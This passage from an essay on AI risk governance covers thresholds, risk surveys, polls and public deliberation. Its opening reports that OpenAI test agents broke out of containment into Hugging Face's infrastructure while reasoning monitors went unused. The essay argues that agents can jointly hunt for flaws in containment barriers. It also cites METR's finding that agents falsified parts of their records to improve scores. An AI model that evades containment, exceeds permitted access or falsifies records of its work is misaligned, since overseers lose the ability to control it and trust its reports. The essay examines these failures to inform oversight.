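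The other failures were fairly ordinary. OpenAI had monitors for its models' reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. It also left out protections that it gives its customers. In a later experiment, those protections made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these missed warnings, which resemble the ignored reports about the relief valve before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

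On 17 August, before either report appeared, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applied Perrow's term to the incident. The term seems about half right. The failures combined in ways that the people responsible didn't understand, but there was plenty of time to recover, and safeguards OpenAI already had might well have prevented the attack.

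The incident also differs from Perrow's cases in a way that makes AI look worse. A valve and a pump fail together by chance, whereas agents can search for a combination of weaknesses and tell each other what they find. Suppose a closed test environment has three barriers, each with a 1 in 10 chance of containing an unknown flaw. All three will have flaws in 1 environment out of 1,000. Even in that environment, a program that got past each barrier by accident once in 1,000 runs would get past all three in only one run out of a billion. Capable agents that were looking for the flaws might get through nearly every time. An analyst who multiplied small probabilities of accidental failure would badly underestimate the danger.

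Agents can also mislead the people who investigate afterwards. METR found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the agents' records it evaluated, though all were on a small scale. Unlike the confusing instruments at Three Mile Island, the agents were trying to get a better score.

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and METR did not try to verify OpenAI's report. METR's team spent six days at the company and needed AI agents to read most of the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

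Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that people and AI in high-risk work must together function as a high-reliability organization, like the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied. OpenAI's new rules move in that direction. For the most severe alerts, staff now have to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing how agents behave together even when each has passed its tests alone. Both measures are sensible ways to reduce the danger and suggest that such accidents aren't inevitable, but it's too early to know how well they work.

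### Who sets the limit

OpenAI was running the tests partly to find out which safeguards its models needed before release. Like other leading developers, it bases such decisions on capability thresholds, which are abilities that a model must not have unless the company takes extra precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which state how much harm is acceptable and with what probability.

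Since 1986, US nuclear regulation has had an explicit risk threshold that people can examine and dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents. An American's chance of accidental death was then about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the limit for reactor accidents was about 1 in 2 million a year.

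A capability threshold might instead be that a model can help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The developer can test for this, at least roughly, by giving parts of the task to the model and some volunteers. The test doesn't measure how many people would try to make a weapon or how often they would succeed.

To apply a risk threshold, the developer would have to estimate those things as well. Suppose it wants to keep the yearly chance that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people below 1 in 10,000. It estimates how many groups will try, how often the model will give them help they couldn't get elsewhere, and how often they will then succeed. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000, half the limit. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 540,000.

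For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use risk thresholds to help set them. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much. This is a reasonable compromise as long as somebody states the acceptable risk. Otherwise that judgement is hidden inside a technical test, as it was when regulators reduced the acceptability of a reactor to the radiation dose at its fence.

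AI developers have mostly not said what probability of severe harm they consider acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to define the levels at which severe risks would be "intolerable". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework doesn't give an acceptable probability for either level. A model can still be released after crossing a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and began releasing it the same week, with restrictions on its most dangerous abilities.

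In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the version it adopted in February 2026, the company would publish risk reports and plans for improving safety but, Semafor reported at the time, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this change is that a pause by Anthropic alone could leave everyone in as much danger as before, or more, if a less careful company then took the lead. But the change also makes the risk Anthropic will accept depend partly on what its rivals do. Maas warned in 2018 that competition would push even well-meaning developers in this direction. People who live with the risk have no more say in the new policy than they had in the old one.

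### Why experts can't agree on a number

Any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is largely a matter of judgement. A reactor analyst can look up how often a pump fails, but nobody has a similar table for AI, because the important failures may come from how a whole system behaves rather than from any one part. Developers also change their models too quickly to build up a long record of any one of them. The outcome depends too on what criminals, companies and governments do with the models, and nobody has ever observed the worst outcome.

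Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, describe a serious attempt to improve such judgements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over shorter periods. They spent months exchanging arguments. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

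| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters and the AI experts hardly changed each other's minds. Their estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of about eight at the end, and there is no good way to choose between them. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but not on questions about 2100. The AI experts knew more about the technology, but they may have chosen to work on its dangers because they already thought the risk was large.

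The problem with a larger survey was that its estimates were inconsistent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. One group gave a median 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, just as different wording changed people's estimates of deaths from influenza in the 1970s.

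Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Many people who know the field therefore think catastrophe is a real possibility, but such estimates are too rough to use as a risk threshold or to settle a decision in a model like Jones's.

### How the public and the experts differ

Most AI experts are still much more cheerful about AI than the public is. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through AI conferences:

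| Opinion | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 11% | 47% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| The government will not regulate AI enough | 58% | 56% |

The last row is surprising because the experts worried about weak regulation as often as the public did, even though they were three times as likely to expect good results. Someone can think AI will probably do a lot of good and still want a regulator to guard against the cases where it doesn't.

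The public and AI experts may also weigh the same risks differently. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 possible developments in areas such as health care, art and warfare. Participants rated how risky and how beneficial each development was, and how they felt about it overall. The researchers calculated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings predicted the overall judgement. Risk had about half as much weight as benefit for the public, and about a third as much for the experts.

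If everyone agreed that an application scored 2 for benefit and 5 for risk, the public's overall judgement would be 2 − ½ × 5, or −0.5, and the experts' would be 2 − ⅓ × 5, or about +0.3. The public would reject the application and the experts would welcome it, although neither group had misunderstood the danger. But these weights are statistical averages over many uses of AI, and they don't show that anybody reasons this way. Even the public gave benefits twice as much weight as risks, which doesn't suggest an obsession with danger.

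### The polls of autumn 2026

Americans heard a great deal about AI in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI explained the July incident, an Anthropic researcher resigned in public over the danger of extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Pollsters then asked people what they thought, and their results about human survival differed widely:

| Poll | Answer | Share of adults |
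|---|---|---|
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October | AI creates a high risk of extinction | 33% |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk | 37% |
| The same poll, adding those who see a moderate risk | | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

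The figures in this table can support different headlines. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds warned of a "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, and most of the others saw a greater risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leads with the 73% who are concerned, but people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely. The lowest figure is probably the best guide to how many people think the danger is large.

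Whether a poll offers a middle position also affects its results. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A few weeks earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. Many of the 57% may not have had a firm opinion.

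The poll results are much more consistent on what to do. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of the Reuters sample thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% opposed one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because they wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. In Perrow's terms, most of these people would "restrict" AI rather than "abandon" it.

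Some polls about AI deserve more suspicion because campaigners paid for them. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for stricter regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Reuters, which doesn't campaign for regulation, got a less lopsided result in the same direction. The majority for caution is therefore real, though campaigners may have exaggerated it.

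These answers don't show how much people care or how much they know. A voter can call extinction a high risk and still choose a candidate because of food prices, and many respondents had probably formed an opinion from a few weeks of alarming news. The availability heuristic would predict a rise in fear after such news, but the one comparison over time shows only a small rise. The share in the Reuters poll who saw a negative effect went from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance in a sample of 1,277.

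### Is AI 4,000 times too dangerous?

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a survey of how much risk the public would accept, in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, with about 150 deaths a year. He writes that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier, and that AI experts consider it 30,000 times riskier.

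The article doesn't show how he got these numbers. The 4,000 seems to refer to deaths per year, not to the risk per flight. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which fits his comparison with five Dreamliner crashes a day, since the airliner holds about 330 people.

The superforecasters' estimates in the table above produce almost exactly this figure. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 31 million lives. The remaining 1.75 percentage points of their 2.13% chance of catastrophe cover events that don't kill everyone. If each kills exactly a tenth of humanity, they add another 14 million. Spread over 75 years, the total is about 607,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the toll from aviation. The AI experts' estimates give about 28,000 times, close to the 30,000 in the article.

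If this reconstruction is right, the result depends on several choices:

- More than two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, which the article doesn't mention. The 2% that it does mention would give a ratio of only about 1,500 if every catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.
- The ratio compares the whole world's deaths from each source. If we use the risk per flight instead, a year of exposure to AI is about 2,200 times as dangerous as one flight, and about 220 times as dangerous as ten.
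- The deaths from aviation are a count, while the deaths from AI are an average over futures in which usually nobody dies and occasionally everybody does.

Aviation is like Technology A in the earlier example, and AI is like Technology B. In the nuclear dispute, experts used expected loss to calm people who feared rare disasters, while Noetel uses it to alarm the public. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths would find even his ratio too low.

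It's also doubtful that the 94% had any of this in mind. A respondent who wants AI to be as safe as an airliner may be thinking of a chatbot or a self-driving car, and may not have considered extinction. Nearly everyone will ask for a high standard of safety if the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it.

The figure of 4,000 deserves little weight, but AI would fall short of commercial aviation's safety standard even if the probability of extinction were very small. For AI's expected death toll to be as low as aviation's, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 700,000, even if AI caused no other deaths. Almost no forecaster puts the chance that low.

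Other questions in the survey mentioned costs, and the answers are more informative. Noetel reports that 80% of the Australians would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, a risk of up to 33% would be worth taking for the 20 extra years alone. People may answer such questions carelessly because the choice is hypothetical. But a gap that large suggests that many people don't want to risk everyone's lives to raise the average lifespan.

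### A different pattern from nuclear power

AI has most of the features that Slovic and his colleagues grouped under dread and unknown risk. It is new, scientists don't fully understand it, and people can't opt out of a catastrophe it might cause. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to make AI safe. One would expect the public to fear AI as it feared nuclear reactors, mainly because of the worst accident that could happen.

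The ABC poll doesn't quite show this. Of five dangers, extinction came last:

| Danger from the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Most people therefore seem more worried about harms they can already see beginning. Half of the sample also said AI was good for them personally, so many people find it useful as well as threatening. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, gave its neighbours electricity they could have got elsewhere.

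Some of the fear of extinction may also reflect other worries. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. Politics matters too, though apparently less than it does for guns. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and the gap could widen now that President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". If it does, Kahan's findings suggest that better education will not close it.

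The largest difference from the nuclear case is that some of the people building AI are more afraid of it than much of the public is. Rasmussen's team and the experts in *Rating the Risks* were far less worried about reactors than much of the public was. By contrast, according to Noetel, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have put the chance of a catastrophe between 2% and 25%. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade.

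Pew's survey shows that they are not typical of all experts. But the same person can be both optimistic and afraid. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Perrow argued that public fear contained information that experts had missed. That part of his case is weaker for AI. Many people now fear an AI catastrophe because experts have told them about it, so their fear adds little to what the experts already know. Another part of his case is stronger, because nobody can say that the public has simply misunderstood the science when leading scientists in the field share its concern. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a few percent chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the developers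 have no special expertise on that question.

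## Public participation in decisions about AI risk, 2023–2026

Since 2023, several companies, universities and local governments have asked ordinary people what they want from AI. Some exercises were about how a model should behave, such as whether a chatbot should give political opinions. Others were about the rules for using AI in a workplace or a county government. Hardly anyone has asked the public Perrow's question, which was whether to build a dangerous technology at all.

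### How a model behaves

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and gradually learns to produce answers like it. Company staff normally write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to get one from the public.

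The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything the training couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.

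To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how similarly they had voted. They multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74, which is high enough. If one group has 800 members, of whom 95% agree, and the other has 200, of whom half agree, overall support is still 86%, but the score is only 0.48. The rule therefore protects a minority from being outvoted, unlike a simple majority vote.

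About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and was equally good at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

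So public input can change a model without making it worse. But participants voted on each principle separately, and nobody asked them what to do when two principles conflict. People can agree that an AI should be helpful and harmless without saying how much danger they would accept for how much help, and any decision about catastrophic risk depends on that trade-off. The model was also only for research, although *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

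OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise that tested whether about 1,000 people in 19 countries agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches the participants' views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

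OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The immediate result was new wording in the Model Spec, which could affect a model only after OpenAI trained that model to follow it.

The public had the least influence over the most serious rules. OpenAI said that the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy, the less likely it would be to adopt a change, and rules against contributing to a catastrophe are near the top. It had reason to be cautious, since people who judge one answer at a time can't see whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a huge scale. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from across the company approve the final text. The exercise did not cover the Preparedness Framework, a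 separate document that contains the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities.

Companies have since consulted more people without giving them more power over decisions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, gives an example in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users how they used its Claude models and what they hoped to use them for. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. In 2026 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also organized a forum on AI agents, which DoorDash and Microsoft joined.

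### What rules apply

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held a citizens' assembly on whether and how its government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to thousands of residents and chose 29 of those who replied to form a group that resembled the county's population. Members received $500 each, heard from experts and debated over three weekends. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass.

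Thirty-five proposals passed. The assembly wanted people to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer an email, and a board of independent experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's systems. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments got 79% and failed, by one vote if all 29 members voted.

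The members also argued about how much risk was acceptable. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%. The county already used AI to suggest questions to emergency call operators, and the two limits would allow 150 or 50 errors per 1,000 suggestions. Neither limit would suit every system, because a bad suggestion during a heart attack matters more than a clumsy translation of a leaflet. One member said the group wanted the oversight board to classify systems by risk, which is better than a single limit.

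Officials had already made some of the most important choices. When members saw the list of AI tools the county was using, one asked why they were there at all. Another had hoped to "basically just stop everything", but came to accept that this was "completely not an option". Some members complained that the facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental effects of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to include in an appendix. County council members said they would consider making the assembly's proposals law, and one expected some to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others excellent.

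Other exercises used larger samples. In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberative poll on the ideas in a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions on jobs, housing and health care. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. The organizers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news, since news reaches participants and controls alike. With only 52 participants, any percentage for Colorado has a margin of error of about 14 points.

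Kris Rose, who worked on public consultation at Meta, notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026. Rose also lists projects in Utah and California. On 5 October 2026, KSAT reported, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks with witnesses from AI companies and some who had recently left them. A hearing gives residents no vote, but Cambridge's 1976 hearings on gene splicing led to a moratorium and a citizens' board.

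Participants in the Snohomish assembly and the Stanford poll dealt with real problems, but they were not asked what chance of catastrophe they would accept. No panel on AI has had a choice comparable to that of the 2017 South Korean panel, which could tell the government to abandon two reactors.

### Whether to build it

The proposal closest to Perrow's position is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

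Both conditions must be met, so the public could keep the ban in place even if every scientist thought the technology safe, but public enthusiasm couldn't lift it against the scientists' advice. Unlike Jones's and Bostrom's calculations, the statement treats public consent as necessary in itself.

The call for public buy-in doesn't define the public or explain how to measure buy-in. If the test were a two-thirds vote of the world's population, India and China together could block superintelligence, while the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would have little influence. If every country had to agree, one small country could block it. A poll, a referendum and a panel that has studied the subject for a month may also give different answers. A company could also win support through advertising without making its system any safer.

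The condition also brings back Perrow's rule that even mistaken fears are a reason to avoid a technology. The rule is easier to defend for superintelligence than for a vaccine, because wrongly allowing superintelligence could kill everyone. But if scientists had shown that superintelligence was safe, and it could cure deadly diseases, people would die of those diseases while the public decided whether to allow it.

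Some developers have asked for a slower pace but not for a public vote. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for models to improve more slowly. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also urged the US government to support an international slowdown. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) welcomes the evaluators but objects that the companies engage them and set the limits the evaluators check. The public may learn more about whether a company keeps its promises without having any say in what the company promises.

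On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord leaves the decision to build with the companies, and directors and auditors, who don't answer to the people at risk, would do most of the checking. Voters have some indirect influence because they elect the president.

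Newman, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) take a position between a ban and self-policing. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, they argue that governments, universities and civil society groups should help set the level of risk at which a company must not release a model. They point out that food and drug companies are not the only judges of their own products' safety. This would make the limits more independent of the companies, but a regulator could follow the advice in full without consulting any ordinary citizens.

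### How much power the public gets

Ovadya directs the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes public decision-making about AI. He and his colleagues created the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power an organization gives to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the public's decision does |
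|---|---|
| 0 | The organization decides alone |
| 1 | The public advises, and the organization does what it likes with the advice |
| 2 | The public's decision takes effect unless the organization vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The decision is binding, provided it is feasible and within the panel's task |
| 4 | Certain events, such as a plan to release a new model, automatically start a binding process |
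| 5 | The public also controls when and how such processes happen |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. Anthropic's research model used the public's principles, but the company had not committed to using them in its products. They say the project could have reached level 2 if rules for accepting or rejecting the principles had been set in advance.

The Snohomish assembly also belongs at level 1. It voted on specific proposals, as level 2 requires, but the council could ignore them without following any set procedure. South Korea's president let his panel decide about the reactors and followed its decision, so that panel came much closer to level 3, though nothing bound him to do so.

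In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier proposes a council that would rank higher than either AI exercise. Its members would be 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would pick three AI constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A company that wanted federal contracts for a model would have to train it on one of the three. This is roughly level 4 for government purchases, because a new council would make the choice every two years even if officials did not want it to. A company could still build any model it liked and sell it to other customers.

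The scale measures how much power people have over a question, not how important the question is. A binding vote on a chatbot's tone would be at level 3, while advice on whether to build superintelligence would be at level 1. A higher level isn't always better, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organization to a process that is unrepresentative, badly informed or easy to manipulate. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of their examples is the safety standard a model must meet before release. Perrow's passive risks, where people have no control over the danger, also fit this description.

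### Speed and secrecy

Critics object that AI moves too fast for citizens' panels, which can take so many months that the model under discussion may be out of date by the end. Landemore proposes working at three speeds. First, AI systems would consult people worldwide online and draft a set of principles within a few months. Groups would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one, which could revise or replace the earlier versions.

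The first stage is fast because AI companies already reach so many people. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026. But those users are self-selected and make up only about an eighth of humanity. A random sample of 1,000 people would probably be more accurate, since its margin of error is only about three percentage points, while adding more users doesn't remove the bias. The companies' own models would also summarize what people thought of the companies. Landemore acknowledges both problems and mentions an Economist investigation which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. Her defence is that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them, but that is a poor reason to accept a biased sample when it is possible to draw a better one.

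A simpler reply is that most decisions about acceptable risk don't depend on the latest model. A panel could decide this year how high a chance of mass death would justify stopping a release, and evaluators could apply that limit to next year's models. It could also agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one of them had a six-minute deadline. No panel could have responded in that time, nor could the company's managers unless they had settled the rules beforehand.

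The risks can also be too technical or too secret for public discussion. Rose suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to follow them and deal with matters such as national security. The National Research Council gave similar advice in 1996. A panel can say whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic is too high without knowing how to make a virus.

But someone has to give the panel the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the evidence is secret, members can't check it, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose the most comforting figure. Independent evaluators could help by giving the panel their own estimate. The Snohomish assembly had a milder version of this problem, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wanted to question the staff whose work they were making rules for,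 and hearing their answers probably wouldn't have made the assembly less independent.

### Rivals in other countries

A vote in one country can't stop a company in another, and some argue that if Americans slow AI development, China will win. American investors once made a similar argument about Japan and gene splicing.

Landemore and Tang reply that the race is a "stag hunt", after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag and leaves only out of fear that someone else will. Suppose a safe, shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that its rival will too. Inspections could raise that confidence. Landemore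 and Tang argue that a citizens' assembly could also be a witness that every side believes, if it were drawn from all of humanity and independent of companies and governments.

This works only if both countries prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. If racing while the other slows is worth 12 instead of 3, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and trust won't help. Landemore and Tang think that each side would prefer a shared slowdown if it trusted its rival, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers the danger small may disagree. The assembly also couldn't inspect data centres itself, so its assurances would be only as reliable as the evidence from whoever did.

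A global citizens' assembly on AI is still some way off. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global assembly that organizers were setting up, but its first subject was climate change. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI policy, published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI policy.

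National decisions can still reduce the danger. Suppose three countries are developing AI and each has a separate 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 14%, and it falls to just under 10% if one country stops. It might fall less, or not at all, if the other two then hurried or if the country that stopped had been the most careful. So the objection is a good reason to seek agreements with rivals, but it doesn't show that voters should have no say over companies in their own country.

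### Consultation as cover, and the effect of fear

A company can use a public consultation to make a decision it has already made look democratic. This objection is strongest against consultations that companies run themselves, because they choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme of grants for experiments in public input, and says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. Rose writes that companies and governments saw many early projects as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from real decisions.

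One remedy is for an organization to announce in advance what the panel may decide, what would count as a reason to reject its advice, and when the organization will reply. Outsiders could then see whether it had kept its word, and the Democracy Levels would help them notice if it overstated how much power it had shared. It would also help if somebody other than the company chose the question, since a consultation on how politely a model should refuse requests is not evidence that the public accepts the model's existence.

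Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies should consult the public even when elected governments can regulate them, because companies have more information, can act faster and operate across borders, and because some governments are not very democratic themselves. These reasons support consulting the public as a supplement to regulation but not as a substitute for it, because only a government can make a rival company follow the result of a consultation.

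Public fear might also damage the institutions that have to manage AI. If every alarming story led to a demand for a ban, regulators could lose the authority to make unpopular but sensible decisions. Rose thinks excluding people does more harm, and giving them a say would rebuild trust. He cites a finding by Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, that public trust there rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new ways to take part. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and had contained Covid-19 unusually well by 2020, so participation probably explains only part of the rise.

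It is not safe to assume that the public trusts elected politicians. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives do. The sample did not represent any country's population, but the result suggests that the loss of trust in politicians extends well beyond people who are afraid of AI.

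The Snohomish assembly gives a little evidence that deliberation can moderate fear without dismissing it. The woman who had wanted to stop everything came to see that AI could be useful for translation, though she was still deeply worried. A software engineer who used AI every day began to think more about its social effects. But some members left doubting that the county would take their work seriously. If it doesn't, they will have more reason to distrust the county.
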